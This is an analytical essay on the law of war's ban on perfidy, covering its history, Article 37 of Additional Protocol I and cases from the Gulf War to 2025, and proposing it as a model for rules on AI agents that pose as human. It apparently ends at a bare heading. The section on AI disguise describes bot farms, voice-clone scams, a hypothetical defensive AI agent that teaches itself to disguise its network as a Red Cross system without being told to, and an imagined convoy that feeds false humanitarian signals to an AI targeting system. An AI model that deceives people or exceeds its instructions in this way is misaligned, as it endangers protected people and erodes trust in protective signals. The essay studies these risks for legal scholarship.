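# Rules against perfidy as a model for norms on AI agents impersonating humans

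## What is perfidy, and why compare it with AI that poses as human?

Perfidy is a kind of deception that the law of war forbids. A fighter commits it by falsely claiming legal protection to win the enemy's trust, then using that trust to kill, injure or capture. The law permits most other deceptions, which lawyers call ruses of war. The Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, offers a clear example of each.

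During the battle for the Saudi town of Khafji, Iraqi soldiers waved a white flag and laid down their weapons. When a Saudi patrol came forward to accept the surrender, other Iraqi soldiers hidden in buildings on both sides of the street opened fire. The US Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on the Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992) treats the ambush as perfidy. It does the same with an Iraqi officer who walked up to Coalition troops with his hands up, then drew a pistol from his boot and fired.

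In the same war Iraq set out dummy tanks, aircraft and missile launchers, some made of wood. A Reuters dispatch in the Cayman Compass, *Iraq's war ruses not all unconventional* (1991), described the decoys as a normal ruse of war and reported that allied aircraft had probably destroyed a number of them in the first days.

Both tricks created a false belief, and either could get people killed, but they differed in what the victim believed and what the law then required of him. A pilot who mistakes a wooden tank for a real one wastes a bomb that no rule obliged him to drop. The Saudi patrol believed that the men in front of it had surrendered, and the law of war obliges a force to accept a surrender that the other side has communicated in time to act on it. Accepting means holding fire and walking out into the open, so the ambush worked only because the patrol obeyed the law.

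The damage can spread beyond the patrol. The Defense Department's report gives four reasons for the ban: perfidy may weaken both sides' respect for the law of war, escalate the fighting, cause the deaths of soldiers who are honestly trying to surrender or carry out humanitarian duties, and make peace harder to restore. The legal scholar Sean Watts goes further in *Law-of-War Perfidy*, writing that a single instance can permanently compromise humanitarian dealings between enemies. The Gulf War does not fit that worst case. The false surrenders made Coalition troops more cautious once the ground offensive began, but the department saw no major effect on operations, and the Coalition went on to take large numbers of prisoners. The department also found no sign that Iraq's leadership had ordered the tricks, and a deliberate campaign of them might have ended differently.

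A third episode from Khafji shows how narrow the definition of perfidy is. Iraqi tanks entered the town with their turrets pointing backwards and swung the guns forward only when the shooting started. Some journalists considered this perfidy, but the Defense Department disagreed because a reversed turret is not a recognised sign of surrender. The turrets' position may well have misled the Coalition troops, who had orders to engage only on clear signs of hostility, but it was not a signal that gives soldiers legal protection.

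### Whom the law protects

The rule on perfidy is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of war or the law of armed conflict. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral organisation that promotes this law and works to protect victims of war, defines IHL in *What is international humanitarian law?* as rules that seek, for humanitarian reasons, to limit the effects of armed conflict. IHL binds both sides equally, whichever started the war.

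Much of it depends on whether a person is a combatant or a civilian. Combatants are the members of a warring party's armed forces, apart from medical and religious personnel. They have a right to fight, and the enemy has a right to attack them, even while they retreat. Everyone else is a civilian, whom the enemy may target only while that person takes a direct part in the fighting.

Combatants also gain protection when they are *hors de combat*, "out of the fight", which means they are in the enemy's hands, have clearly expressed an intention to surrender, or are too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. They keep that protection only while they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Medical staff, hospitals and ambulances are also protected, and the ICRC's *Whom does IHL protect?* (2017) explains that a red cross, red crescent or red crystal on a white background identifies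 them.

"Protected status" is any position that shields a person or thing from attack in this way. Soldiers usually have to recognize it quickly and from a distance, so the system relies on signs such as a white flag, an emblem on a truck, a United Nations uniform, or ordinary clothes and empty hands. Signs that announce protected status, such as the flag and the emblem, are called protective indicators. Each one means that the enemy must hold fire, and most are easy to fake.

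### What Article 37 forbids and allows

The modern rule is Article 37 of Additional Protocol I (AP I), a treaty of 1977 that supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states. Its first paragraph forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by resort to perfidy. It then defines perfidy as an act that invites the adversary's confidence, leading him to believe that he is entitled to protection under IHL or obliged to give it, with intent to betray that confidence. The ICRC's *Additional Protocol I of 1977* prints the full text, which includes four examples of perfidy:

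- pretending to want to negotiate under a flag of truce, or pretending to surrender;
- pretending to be disabled by wounds or sickness;
- pretending to be a civilian or other non-combatant;
- pretending to have protected status by using the signs, emblems or uniforms of the United Nations, or of a neutral state or another state outside the conflict.

The red cross is missing from this list, but soldiers can still commit perfidy by misusing it. According to the Reuters dispatch, a Lebanese commando used a Red Cross ambulance in 1985, which the ICRC denounced at the time. Article 38 separately forbids any improper use of the emblem, and Article 39 covers the flags and uniforms of enemies and neutrals.

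Pretending to be a civilian is the form of perfidy that has drawn attention most recently. In January 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the US Department of Defense had used an aircraft painted to look civilian in an attack on 2 September 2025 that killed eleven people on a boat. In *Did the U.S. Plane Resembling a Civilian Plane Used in Boat Strike*, Zagaris (2026) examines the legal question raised by the paint.

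Under the second paragraph of Article 37, ruses of war are not prohibited. A ruse is an act meant to mislead an adversary, or to make him act recklessly, that breaks no rule of IHL and does not invite his confidence about protection under that law. The treaty gives four examples: camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. All four have long histories. According to the National Gallery of Art in Washington, a US unit known as the Ghost Army staged phantom divisions in the Second World War with inflatable tanks, dummy guns, recorded battlefield sound and fabricated radio traffic. Ukraine uses inflatable decoys today. Forces News' *The art of deception* describes a Russian video of a drone homing in on what looks like a Ukrainian rocket launcher but is a cheap balloon.

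Ruses can save lives. Before the ground offensive of 1991, the Coalition persuaded Iraqi commanders that the main attack would fall on eastern Kuwait, with a landing from the sea. The US Defense Department believed that this reduced Coalition losses and probably Iraqi ones too. That is the winning side's own estimate, but a defence facing the wrong way could plausibly collapse with less killing.

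The United States has never joined AP I, yet the department's report quotes the Protocol's wording on ruses as a correct statement of the law. Some elements of the perfidy rule are still disputed. For instance, the United States does not accept that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, forbids perfidy that leads only to capture.

### Four kinds of AI disguise

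AI impersonation means that an AI system leads someone to believe it is human, whether a real person or an invented one. The system is often an AI agent, which takes actions towards a goal, such as sending messages or running software, with little step-by-step direction. Its operator is the person or body that deploys it and directs its use. Four kinds of impersonation need to be distinguished, because they differ in what the AI pretends and whom it fools.

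An AI system can pose as a person who does not exist. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes bot farms that create thousands of plausible social media profiles to promote a candidate or spread disinformation, exploiting people's habit of judging a claim by how many others seem to believe it. Chatbots that imitate a bank or government agency to collect passwords invent an employee of a real institution. The Ghost Army used a similar deception without AI when its radio traffic implied soldiers who were not there.

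An AI system can impersonate a real person, usually through a deepfake, which is an AI-made image, recording or video that falsely appears to show a real person or event. A short audio sample is enough to clone a voice. A fraudster can then use the cloned voice to call a relative, invent an emergency and ask for money. The scam works because people trust a voice they know. Unlike an invented profile, it also wrongs the person whose voice was cloned, who never agreed to its use.

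An AI system could pose as a person whom IHL protects. For example, a synthetic voice on an open radio channel could claim to be a medic with wounded aboard or a soldier who wants to surrender. A system could also pose as a protected organisation. *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), by Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, was published by the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. It discusses AI agents that defend military computer networks and learn by trial and error which measures reduce attacks. If an agent's data showed that attackers tend to leave the ICRC's systems alone, it could disguise its own network as one of them without being told to. Kwik and Wiese present this as a feasible scenario, not as something that has already happened.

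The target of the deception may be a machine rather than a person. Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei open the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) with an imagined convoy. An AI surveillance system detects humanitarian transponder codes, movements typical of a medical evacuation, and digital signatures that match a registry of protected vehicles. It recommends holding fire, and a second system, which controls the weapons, does so. Minutes later the convoy, made up entirely of unmanned carriers, releases armed drones that kill and wound the defenders. As early as 2001, *Internet Attacks*, a paper on the rules for using force in information warfare, classed it as perfidy to manipulate an enemy's information systems into identifying US military targets as neutral.

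The last of these is not strictly AI impersonation, because nobody comes to believe that a machine is human. It belongs with the others because it is an AI disguise that exploits the same protective signals, and because it raises the hardest legal dispute. The definition of perfidy refers to confidence and belief, and Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, doubts that an AI system can have either.

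The kinds also overlap. The cloned voice of a real army doctor would be a deepfake and a false claim to protection at once.

Some AI deceptions fall outside all four. *Personhood credentials* (2024) warns of agents that openly identify as AI but claim to act for a user who does not exist. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia is integrating AI models into its cognitive warfare campaign against Ukraine*, Russian sources have posted AI-altered videos of flag-raisings at scale since June 2026 to claim ground that Russian forces had not taken. Those videos are deceptive, but they impersonate nobody and make no claim to protection. Under Article 37 alone, they look like misinformation, which the treaty lists among the ruses.

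### Why the comparison attracts

That last example shows much of the appeal. People who worry about AI that passes for human often turn first to a general remedy. The main one so far is bot-disclosure laws, which require that people know when they are dealing with a machine or forbid misleading them about it. The perfidy rule is narrower. It allows for the fact that adversaries will lie, and prohibits only the few false signals whose abuse would make restraint too dangerous to practise. Jean-Philippe Lavoyer, a legal expert at the ICRC, told Reuters in 1991 that the law demands a basic minimum of fairness from those who fight. States at war with each other have lived with such a rule for generations, despite having every reason to cheat. Soldiers still accept surrenders, though the rule has not stopped every cheat, as Khafji showed.

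A rule on AI modelled on the ban on perfidy would have to say which trust deserves protection and what counts as betraying it. It could then distinguish between a decoy server, a fictional character in a game and a cloned voice begging a parent for money.

It is far from obvious, however, that the rule against perfidy fits AI impersonation. Being human is not in itself a protected status in war, since combatants are human and the enemy may shoot them. The signals that are protected in war are few and mostly written down, whereas no emblem or treaty protects a family's trust in a familiar voice. Soldiers expect the enemy to deceive them, but most people do not expect deception when they answer the telephone at home. The term "adversary" would also have to be adapted before it could apply to a customer, a voter or a lonely person talking to a chatbot. The question is whether the logic of the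 rule still holds in these different conditions, and whether anyone could enforce the result against operators who can simultaneously run thousands of AI agents posing as human.

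## How did the law come to forbid some tricks in war and allow the rest?

Soldiers condemned treachery long before it had a legal definition. Solis, in *Ruses and Perfidy*, quotes the seventh-century caliph Abu Bakr ordering his forces to avoid perfidy and make no false treaties. In medieval Europe the ban was part of chivalry, the knights' code of honour, and was enforced by revenge. Watts writes that custom approved endless blood feuds to avenge a knight killed by an enemy's treachery. Words for treachery were used loosely. British and American military codes applied "treacherous" to soldiers who corresponded with the enemy, and Thomas Jefferson complained of perfidy in the Declaration of Independence because of the conduct of Britain's mercenaries.

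Early writers on the law of war tried to work out which deceptions were tolerable. In 1563, Pierino Belli held that a commander must keep faith with an enemy but may use any deception that involves no treachery, a nearly circular rule. In 1612, Alberico Gentili let commanders answer treachery with treachery. Cornelius van Bynkershoek, a Dutch jurist who was otherwise very permissive about methods of war, gave the clearest reasoning in 1737. He considered every deceit lawful except perfidy, because enemies who make a promise to each other stop being enemies in matters the promise covers.

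Bynkershoek's argument works well for a truce or a safe-conduct, but less well for a soldier who plays dead and then shoots, since he has promised nothing.

### From Lieber's code to The Hague

The American Civil War produced the first modern code of the laws of war. Henry Halleck, the Union's commanding general, asked a professor, Francis Lieber, which irregular fighters deserved treatment as prisoners of war and which his officers could punish. He was so pleased with the answer that he ordered 5,000 copies, according to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Lieber Code*. In December 1862 the War Department appointed Lieber and four generals to draft a wider code, and the army issued it in April 1863.

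Lieber's *Instructions for the Government of Armies of the United States* allowed "such deception as does not involve the breaking of good faith". The two sides could pledge good faith in an agreement made during the war, or the modern law of war could presume it. Presumed good faith filled the gap in Bynkershoek's argument, because a soldier who plays dead has made no promise but exploits a restraint that the law expects of his enemy.

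Lieber's idea of perfidy was still much broader than today's. He called it perfidy to use the enemy's national flag to deceive them in battle, and he held that anyone who did so lost all claim to the protection of the laws of war. Troops who fought in enemy uniform without a clear mark of their own could expect no quarter, meaning the enemy did not have to spare them if they surrendered. Lieber reserved his harshest words, "infamy or fiendishness", for deception by the flags that marked hospitals. He added that such an abuse might justify the enemy in refusing to respect those flags, a penalty that would fall on patients who had no part in the deception.

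European governments met in Brussels in 1874 and drafted the *Project of an International Declaration concerning the Laws and Customs of War*, usually called the Brussels Declaration. It forbids "murder by treachery" of people belonging to the hostile nation or army. A separate clause forbids improper use of the flag of truce, of the enemy's flag, insignia and uniform, and of the badges of the Geneva Convention. The next article permits ruses of war. Lieber had treated a false enemy flag as a kind of perfidy, but the Brussels text made it a separate offence.

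Governments never ratified the declaration, so the Institute of International Law, a private association of jurists, published a manual on which each state could base its own legislation. *The Laws of War on Land* (1880), known as the Oxford Manual, requires armies to abstain from "all perfidious, unjust, or tyrannical acts". Under the heading that the struggle must be honourable, it also forbids "treacherous attempts upon the life of an enemy", and gives two examples: keeping assassins in pay and pretending to surrender. Both acts are dishonourable, but only the false surrender necessarily abuses a legal protection.

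Binding treaty law followed with the Hague Regulations, best known in their 1907 version. Article 23 forbids killing or wounding "treacherously" anyone who belongs to the hostile nation or army, and keeps a separate ban on the improper use of flags and uniforms. Article 24 permits ruses. The Regulations do not define treachery, and they omit the Oxford Manual's two examples. The Hague clause is wider than the Brussels one because it covers wounding as well as killing, but it does not mention treacherous attempts, which Lieber and the Oxford Manual had both condemned.

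### The Skorzeny trial

The most famous case about disguise under the Hague rules concerned the German commando leader Otto Skorzeny. In October 1944 Hitler told him to form a brigade of English-speaking Germans, equipped with American uniforms and weapons. The brigade was to follow the German tanks through the American lines in the Ardennes and seize bridges over the river Maas. The breakthrough fell short, so the brigade gave up its mission and joined the fighting near Malmedy.

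A US Army court at Dachau tried Skorzeny and nine others in August and September 1947. The National Archives' *Records of United States Army War Crimes Trials* (1982) lists four charges: fighting in American uniform, torturing and killing more than a hundred American prisoners, taking prisoners' uniforms and belongings, and misusing Red Cross parcels. The court dismissed the charge of torture and killing for lack of evidence and eventually acquitted all ten men.

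The acquittal may reflect a lack of evidence rather than a ruling that soldiers may wear enemy uniform until they fight. Most interpreters of the law did think this was allowed, according to the National Archives, so the prosecution had to prove that the defendants had gone into combat in American dress. Brigade members had certainly appeared in operational areas in American uniforms with German parachute tunics, but there was little evidence that they had fought in them.

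The court gave no reasons, however. The judges may have accepted the legal distinction, or they may have found the facts unproven. In commentary collected by the Case Matrix Network, an online reference service for war crimes lawyers, Knut Dörmann points out that the procedure required only a finding of guilty or not guilty, so no safe conclusion can be drawn from the verdict. Michael Cottier, relying on Dieter Fleck, adds that the analysis published with the law report overlooked both the drafting history of the Hague clause on uniforms and the conditions of modern war.

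Article 39 of AP I later settled much of what the court had left open. It forbids using enemy uniforms during attacks or to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations. Skorzeny's plan would have broken that rule before anyone fired a shot. It would not have been perfidy in the modern sense, though. An American sentry who mistakes a man for a comrade and lets him pass does so out of loyalty to his own side, not because he thinks the law of war protects the man.

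Custom also explains some of the boundaries. Warships may still fly false colours if they show their true flag before opening fire, but commentators hold that military aircraft have never been allowed to carry false markings.

### The draft of 1973 and the Geneva conference

In the early 1970s the ICRC consulted government experts about the new protocols to the Geneva Conventions that it was preparing. Most of the experts wanted a general definition of perfidy, though they expected it to be hard to write. They also thought it essential that the same definition apply to both wars between states and civil wars. They had less trouble with the list of examples.

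The ICRC's *Draft Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions of August 12, 1949* (1973) put the rule against perfidy in Article 35, which became Article 37 in the final treaty. The draft defined perfidy as acts "inviting the confidence of the adversary with intent to betray that confidence", without limiting the kind of confidence. The ICRC's commentary was almost as broad, describing perfidy as making the adversary feel bound "by a legal or moral rule" to hold back, or to neglect precautions he needs. Some of the experts had proposed a narrower definition, under which the deceiver must lead his adversary to expect protection under international law.

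States then negotiated the text at a diplomatic conference in Geneva, which held four sessions between February 1974 and June 1977. The Swiss Federal Political Department's *Official Records of the Diplomatic Conference* (1978) show that the conference assigned perfidy to its third committee. In April 1976 the committee's American rapporteur, George Aldrich, suggested that the working group finish the articles on quarter and on the crews of disabled aircraft before turning to related articles, including the one on perfidy. The committee completed the perfidy article during that session. States adopted the protocols on 8 June 1977. *The 1977 Protocols* (Kosirnik, 1997) describes the four years of negotiations as arduous.

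The final definition follows the narrower proposal. It drops the moral rule and requires that the adversary's confidence concern protection under the law of armed conflict. The draft had defined a ruse as a deception that did not invite the enemy's confidence at all, but under the treaty a ruse may invite any confidence except confidence about legal protection.

If a double agent earns a general's personal trust and then leads him into an ambush, the 1973 definition, read literally, covers the betrayal. The 1977 definition does not, because the general's trust in the agent is not a belief about what the law of war allows or requires. Using enemy uniforms falls outside the 1977 definition for the same reason. The ICRC had described the ban on enemy uniforms as an application of the perfidy rule, but that description no longer fitted after 1977.

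### What the drafters gained and gave up

In a 2020 article on perfidy in cyberspace, Price defends the newer test. The law defines ruses by exclusion, so the definition of perfidy helps mark the limit of permitted deception. If the law set that limit at "treachery" without defining the word, the limit would depend on each side's idea of fairness, and nobody could enforce it. An objective test lets soldiers know in advance which deceptions are illegal, and it is flexible enough to cover civilians, who wear no emblem that a treaty could list.

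Watts thinks the law lost too much when states narrowed the rule. He describes the modern version as "a narrowly codified legal algorithm" that suits legal advisers and courts better than it suits soldiers, who once had a principle they could grasp by intuition. He accepts that the newer wording may make prosecution easier, but he thinks it leaves out many acts of bad faith, and that only a broader definition, agreed by states, can stop the erosion of the law.

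Another limitation is that Article 37 applies only when perfidy succeeds in killing, injuring or capturing an adversary. Corn (2023), in *The Case for Attempted Perfidy*, argues that this makes the rule too weak a deterrent and that the law should also treat attempted perfidy as a violation. Lieber and the Oxford Manual had already covered attempts.

Price partly answers this worry. A force that sends men forward under a flag of truce only to delay the enemy does not violate the perfidy rule, because nobody is hurt, but it does violate the absolute ban on misusing the flag. This answer covers only cases that involve a flag or an emblem. The Iraqi officer had raised his hands but carried no flag. If Coalition troops had found the pistol in his boot before he could draw it, he would not have broken the rule against perfidy, on Price's and Corn's reading of Article 37.

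The drafters also gave up the single definition that the experts had considered essential. The 1973 draft of the second protocol, on civil wars, included an article on perfidy, but the version that states adopted does not. Jackson argues that the rule should apply in those wars anyway, and that prosecutions for perfidy are necessary to protect civilians there.

International criminal law has since adopted part of this prohibition. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, uses the older Hague wording and makes it a war crime to kill or wound "treacherously". It contains a similar crime for civil wars, which Case Matrix Network reproduces with commentary. The court's Elements of Crimes, a guide to what prosecutors must prove, define this in modern terms: the perpetrator must have invited the confidence or belief of one or more persons about legal protection.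 Cottier, in commentary that Case Matrix Network also collects, interprets the crime through examples based largely on Article 37. The old word therefore has most of the modern meaning, but the Rome Statute does not make it a crime to capture an adversary by perfidy.

### Why forbid perfidy at all?

Honour is the oldest reason. Lieber wrote that men who fight each other in public war "do not cease on this account to be moral beings". Honour explains why the Oxford Manual grouped hired assassins with false surrenders, and soldiers can apply it without a lawyer. But honourable people disagree about tricks. Bynkershoek remarked that Hugo Grotius, the most influential early writer on international law, had found authorities on both sides of whether stratagem was as acceptable as open force.

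Price gives the greatest weight to the safety of protected people. A soldier who spares civilians would have a reason to shoot first if the enemy could lawfully exploit his restraint to kill him, and the next person he met in ordinary clothes might be a real civilian. This best explains the ban on fighting in civilian disguise, which has little to do with promises or negotiations.

The law also forbids some tricks because enemies must be able to communicate to end a war. Lieber excluded from military necessity any hostile act that makes the return to peace "unnecessarily difficult", and Price notes that a conflict can stop short of annihilation only if the two sides have some reliable way to deal with each other. Watts builds his account on this point, treating the ban on perfidy as a minimum pledge of trust between enemies, and he doubts that an effective law of war could exist without it.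 A false surrender therefore also damages the means by which later soldiers might surrender.

Article 37 fits the safety of protected people better than it fits honour, because its test is a false claim to protection. It fits Watts's reason, the harm to trust, less well. A false surrender that fails can damage trust as much as one that succeeds, since both teach the enemy that raised hands may be a trick, but Article 37 covers only the one that succeeds.

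Anyone who borrows the rule for AI has to choose among these reasons. A rule based on honour would forbid almost any machine that passes for human, including a game character that fools a player for a minute. A rule based on safety would have to identify whom a false signal endangers. If the aim is to keep a channel of communication usable, the harm can begin before anyone loses anything. A father who recognises a fake of his daughter's voice and hangs up keeps his money, but he may also hang up when she really calls for help. A rule that required a completed injury, as Article 37 does, would not cover the fake call.

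## What makes a deception perfidious under Additional Protocol I?

Article 37 defines perfidy in one sentence and states the ban in another. The definition has three conditions: an act that invites confidence, a belief about legal protection, and an intent to betray that confidence. The ban adds a fourth, resulting harm. An operation must meet all four at once to violate the article, according to *Perfidy and ruses of war*, an entry in an online guide to cyber law from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia. A false surrender that fails can therefore meet the definition of perfidy without violating the article.

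### The four conditions

The deceiver must do something that invites trust. In October 2000 two men in civilian clothes brought a civilian boat alongside the American destroyer USS Cole at Aden, in Yemen, waved to the crew and set off hidden explosives, killing 17 sailors. Jackson's *Perfidy in Non-International Armed Conflicts* quotes the perfidy charge against Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, whom the United States accuses of the bombing. The charge relies on the clothes, the boat and the wave. A fighter in the same clothes who shot a sailor from a hiding place on the quay would have surprised the sailor without inviting his trust.

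The trust must also concern protection under IHL. In April 2011 a suicide bomber in Afghanistan used an ambulance to get into a police checkpoint, where he killed six people. IHL protects ambulances, so the trick meets this condition. If he had used a stolen army truck, he might have got just as close, but the guards would have mistaken him for an ally rather than someone the law required them to spare. A belief in protection based only on morality or another branch of law does not count. Lawyers dispute whether a machine can hold the necessary belief.

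The false belief can also be that the adversary himself is safe. Jackson retells a story from Bynkershoek about a Dutch sea captain who offered the governor of the Canary Islands passage on his ship, then held him prisoner for ransom.

Intent to betray separates an assassin from a spy. Corn compares two people caught in civilian clothes. One has come through the main gate of a military compound with concealed weapons and is close to likely targets. The other is gathering intelligence. The first very probably meant to use the guards' trust to kill. The second may have helped someone else to kill later, but he used his disguise to collect information, which IHL permits. *I Spy* (2025), a post on the Lieber Institute's blog Articles of War, finds that permission in the same Hague article that allows ruses.

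Duke University's *Perfidious planes?* (2026) cites the law professor Michael Schmitt for the view that a disguised attacker who makes his real status clear moments before he attacks may also have a defence against a charge of perfidy. The victim could still have too little time to take cover.

Finally, someone must suffer the harm listed in the article. Damage to property alone is not enough. The charges against al-Nashiri also cover a failed attempt to bomb another destroyer, USS The Sullivans, using the same kind of disguise. For that attack, prosecutors charged attempted murder, with perfidy as the means.

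The harm must also follow closely from the false belief. The International Criminal Court's elements, which Corn quotes, require that the perpetrator "made use of" the victim's belief in killing or injuring him. Michael Bothe, Karl Josef Partsch and Waldemar Solf write in a leading commentary on the Protocols that a remote connection is not enough. For example, if a fighter feigns injury as part of a plan for a later ambush, a killing in that ambush falls outside the ban if it does not result directly from the feigned injury. Corn notes that a close connection also helps to prove intent, since a disguise used seconds before a shooting is harder to explain innocently.

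### A white flag raised to gain time

Suppose a company is retreating across a river and needs an hour to get its guns over. Its commander sends an officer forward with a white flag to discuss terms the commander has no intention of accepting. The enemy stops firing and listens, the guns cross, and the officer walks back unharmed.

A commander who raises a flag of truce and pretends to want to negotiate invites the enemy's confidence, and this is the treaty's first example of perfidy. The enemy holds fire because IHL protects the person carrying the flag, and the commander intended from the start to exploit that restraint. But if he has not killed, injured or captured anyone, he has not violated Article 37.

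A soldier who deliberately misuses the flag of truce violates Article 38, whatever the result. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocols, which Corn quotes, agrees, but says that the misuse does not directly violate the ban on perfidy if nobody is killed, injured or captured. The commentary expresses unease about this and describes a "grey area" between perfidy and ruses. Corn objects that the absence of deaths does not make a deception more like a ruse. He thinks the test is whether it exploits the enemy's respect for the law. The treaty text supports him, because a ruse must not break any rule of IHL, and misusing the flag does.

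Small changes to the story change the answer. The last column of the table below applies the Rome Statute. According to commentary on Case Matrix Network, misuse of a flag of truce is a crime under the Statute only if it results in death or serious injury.

| What the company does | Article 37 | Article 38 | Crime under the Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves its guns during the talks and harms nobody | Not violated | Violated | No |
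| Captures soldiers who came out to talk | Violated | Violated | No |
| Shoots soldiers who came out to talk | Violated | Violated | Yes |
| Moves its guns, lets the truce end and shells the enemy an hour later | Probably not violated | Violated | Doubtful |

### Emblems and uniforms

Article 38 is simpler than Article 37 because it protects the sign itself. It forbids improper use of the red cross and the other emblems and signals that the Geneva Conventions provide for, deliberate misuse of other recognised protective signs, and any use of the United Nations emblem without the organisation's permission. A violation does not require proof that anyone believed the sign, that anyone was harmed, or that the user intended to betray. The ICRC defines misuse of its emblems as any use that IHL does not expressly authorise. An army that paints a red cross on an ammunition truck to save it from air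 attack breaks the rule, even if the truck never goes near an enemy soldier.

This strictness suits signs that soldiers must be able to trust at a glance, but it is harder to apply to civilian clothes, which most people wear. A soldier who puts on a farmer's coat to slip past a patrol and harms nobody breaks neither article. Corn reports that most authorities do not regard fighting out of uniform as a war crime in itself, although American prosecutors have tried to treat it as one.

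Killing under a false emblem also has heavier legal consequences. AP I makes perfidious use of protective emblems a "grave breach" if it causes death or serious injury, and states must prosecute or extradite anyone suspected of a grave breach. Killing in civilian disguise violates Article 37 but is not listed as a grave breach.

Article 39 prohibits soldiers from using the uniforms, flags or insignia of neutral states at any point in an armed conflict. Wearing a false neutral uniform can also amount to perfidy, because it suggests that the wearer belongs to a state outside the war. The ban on enemy uniforms, which Skorzeny's plan would have broken, is narrower. According to the ICRC commentary that Case Matrix Network summarises, its prohibition on using them in attacks also covers the preparatory stage. CCDCOE's *Misuse of established indicators* records some experts' broader view that any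 use of an enemy uniform to deceive is improper, whether before or after an attack. Article 39 does not change the existing rules on espionage or on flags at sea.

### Fighters who cannot distinguish themselves

If every armed man in civilian clothes counted as feigning civilian status, a resistance movement in occupied territory could hardly fight without committing perfidy. According to the ICRC commentary, this problem divided the committee that drafted Article 37. Dropping false civilian status from the examples of perfidy would have undermined the distinction between civilians and combatants, but keeping it without limits would have destroyed a compromise on guerrillas that the states had already reached.

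That compromise, Article 44(3), normally requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack. Where the nature of the fighting makes this impossible, a fighter keeps his combatant status if he carries his weapons openly during each engagement and while the enemy can see him moving into position for an attack he will take part in. Acts that meet these requirements are not considered perfidious.

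A guerrilla in a work shirt who approaches a patrol openly carrying a rifle may therefore open fire without committing perfidy. His clothes may confuse the patrol, but the rifle shows that he is a fighter. If he hides a pistol under the shirt, walks up as a passer-by and shoots, the exception does not apply. If the enemy captures him, he also loses the right to prisoner-of-war status, although Article 44(4) still gives him equivalent protections.

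The United States objected strongly. According to Jackson, Abraham Sofaer, then the State Department's legal adviser, argued that terrorists in wars of "national liberation" could hide among civilians until the moment of attack and still avoid a charge of perfidy. Self-interest also played a part. In a 1985 review quoted by Corn, the Joint Chiefs of Staff observed that American forces were more likely to meet guerrillas as enemies than as allies.

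Corn thinks the exception is narrower than its critics fear. It applies only where a fighter cannot distinguish himself from civilians, and he must still carry his weapon openly when the enemy most needs to know whom he may shoot. The objection is strongest before then, because a fighter may look like any other villager until he begins to deploy, and soldiers who know this have a reason to suspect villagers.

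### Capture and attempts

The dispute over capture concerns states that have not joined AP I, mainly the United States. The ICRC's study of customary law includes capture in the rule it considers binding on every state. The US *Law of War Manual* says cautiously that inviting false confidence to capture enemies "may not be prohibited". The Hague Regulations and the Rome Statute omit capture, which supports the American view.

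Jackson finds support for the narrower view in a Colombian hostage rescue. Colombian forces broke into the radio network of the FARC, a guerrilla movement, and persuaded it that a Venezuelan "humanitarian airlift" would move its hostages and some of their guards. Officials had ordered protective emblems removed from the aircraft, but one team member wore a shirt with a visible red cross. The press criticised the shirt, and Colombia said that its misuse was unintended. Few people called the operation perfidy, and Jackson presumes this was because states do not agree that perfidious capture is forbidden. The muted reaction is weak evidence of a legal view, since people had an obvious reason to welcome the hostages' release. The case for including capture is that it also damages trust. A soldier who learns that humanitarian flights may be traps has reason to fire on the next one, even if the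 last trap killed nobody.

Corn's proposal to punish attempts rests on the same reasoning, since a failed attack in civilian disguise also leads soldiers to doubt civilians. Under the present rule, a commander can also escape responsibility for a failed attack because there is no completed crime. Corn would require proof that the accused specifically intended to exploit the enemy's respect for IHL and had gone beyond preparation.

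Corn admits that this boundary is hard to locate when somebody interrupts the plan. A careless court might also infer perfidy whenever soldiers capture an armed man out of uniform, which Corn expressly rejects. He expects few prosecutions and values the change more for its effect on what commanders would teach and forbid.

Existing law already covers some failed attacks. The Rome Statute punishes attempts to commit any of its crimes, which include treacherous killing. American prosecutors instead charged a young Afghan, Mohammed Jawad, with attempted murder, accusing him of throwing a grenade from a crowd in Kabul into a vehicle carrying two American service members and their interpreter. The judge allowed them to try to prove at trial that his conduct was perfidious. Corn's change would matter most for Article 37, which sets out what armies may not do.

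### Weapons that look like civilian objects

Lawyers also disagree about whether disguising a weapon, rather than a fighter, as civilian is perfidy. A Harvard manual on air and missile warfare says it is perfidious for a military aircraft to feign civilian status, for example with painted civilian markings. Canada's military manual takes a similar position when the aircraft commits a hostile act. A gunner who lets an apparent airliner pass does so because IHL protects civilian objects as well as people.

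On the other hand, Article 37's example refers to "civilian, non-combatant status", which seems to describe people rather than objects. IHL is also fairly permissive about military use of civilian objects. Articles of War's *Operation Spider Web and Instrumentalizing Civilian Objects* (2025) gives the example of soldiers who find a van with the keys in it and drive it across the battlefield. They break no targeting rule, but the van becomes a military objective that the enemy may attack. The law forbids human shields but has no clear equivalent for objects, and some scholars think that using civilian objects to deceive may fall outside the perfidy ban.

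The van example shows that soldiers may use a civilian vehicle and that the enemy may then attack it, but it leaves open whether the soldiers may rely on the vehicle's innocent appearance to get close enough to kill.

Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 came close to raising the question of perfidy. The Ukrainian security service smuggled drones into Russia, hid them under the roofs of wooden cabins that looked like ordinary freight, and recruited Russian lorry drivers who apparently knew nothing of the plan. The lorries stopped at fuel stations and lay-bys near four bases. The roofs opened by remote control, 117 drones took off, and by Ukraine's count they damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft.

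Ukraine's drone attack at least arguably met the first two conditions of Article 37, because the cabins made the load look like harmless cargo, which IHL protects from attack. The drivers were real civilians, so only the load was in disguise. But the targets were aircraft, and Article 37 does not cover the destruction of property. If Ukraine had sent the drones against a barracks, the dispute about disguised objects would have been unavoidable. Ukraine also exposed the drivers to danger without their knowledge, a separate problem that *Articles of War* links to the rules on human shields.

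### Civil wars and the boat strike of September 2025

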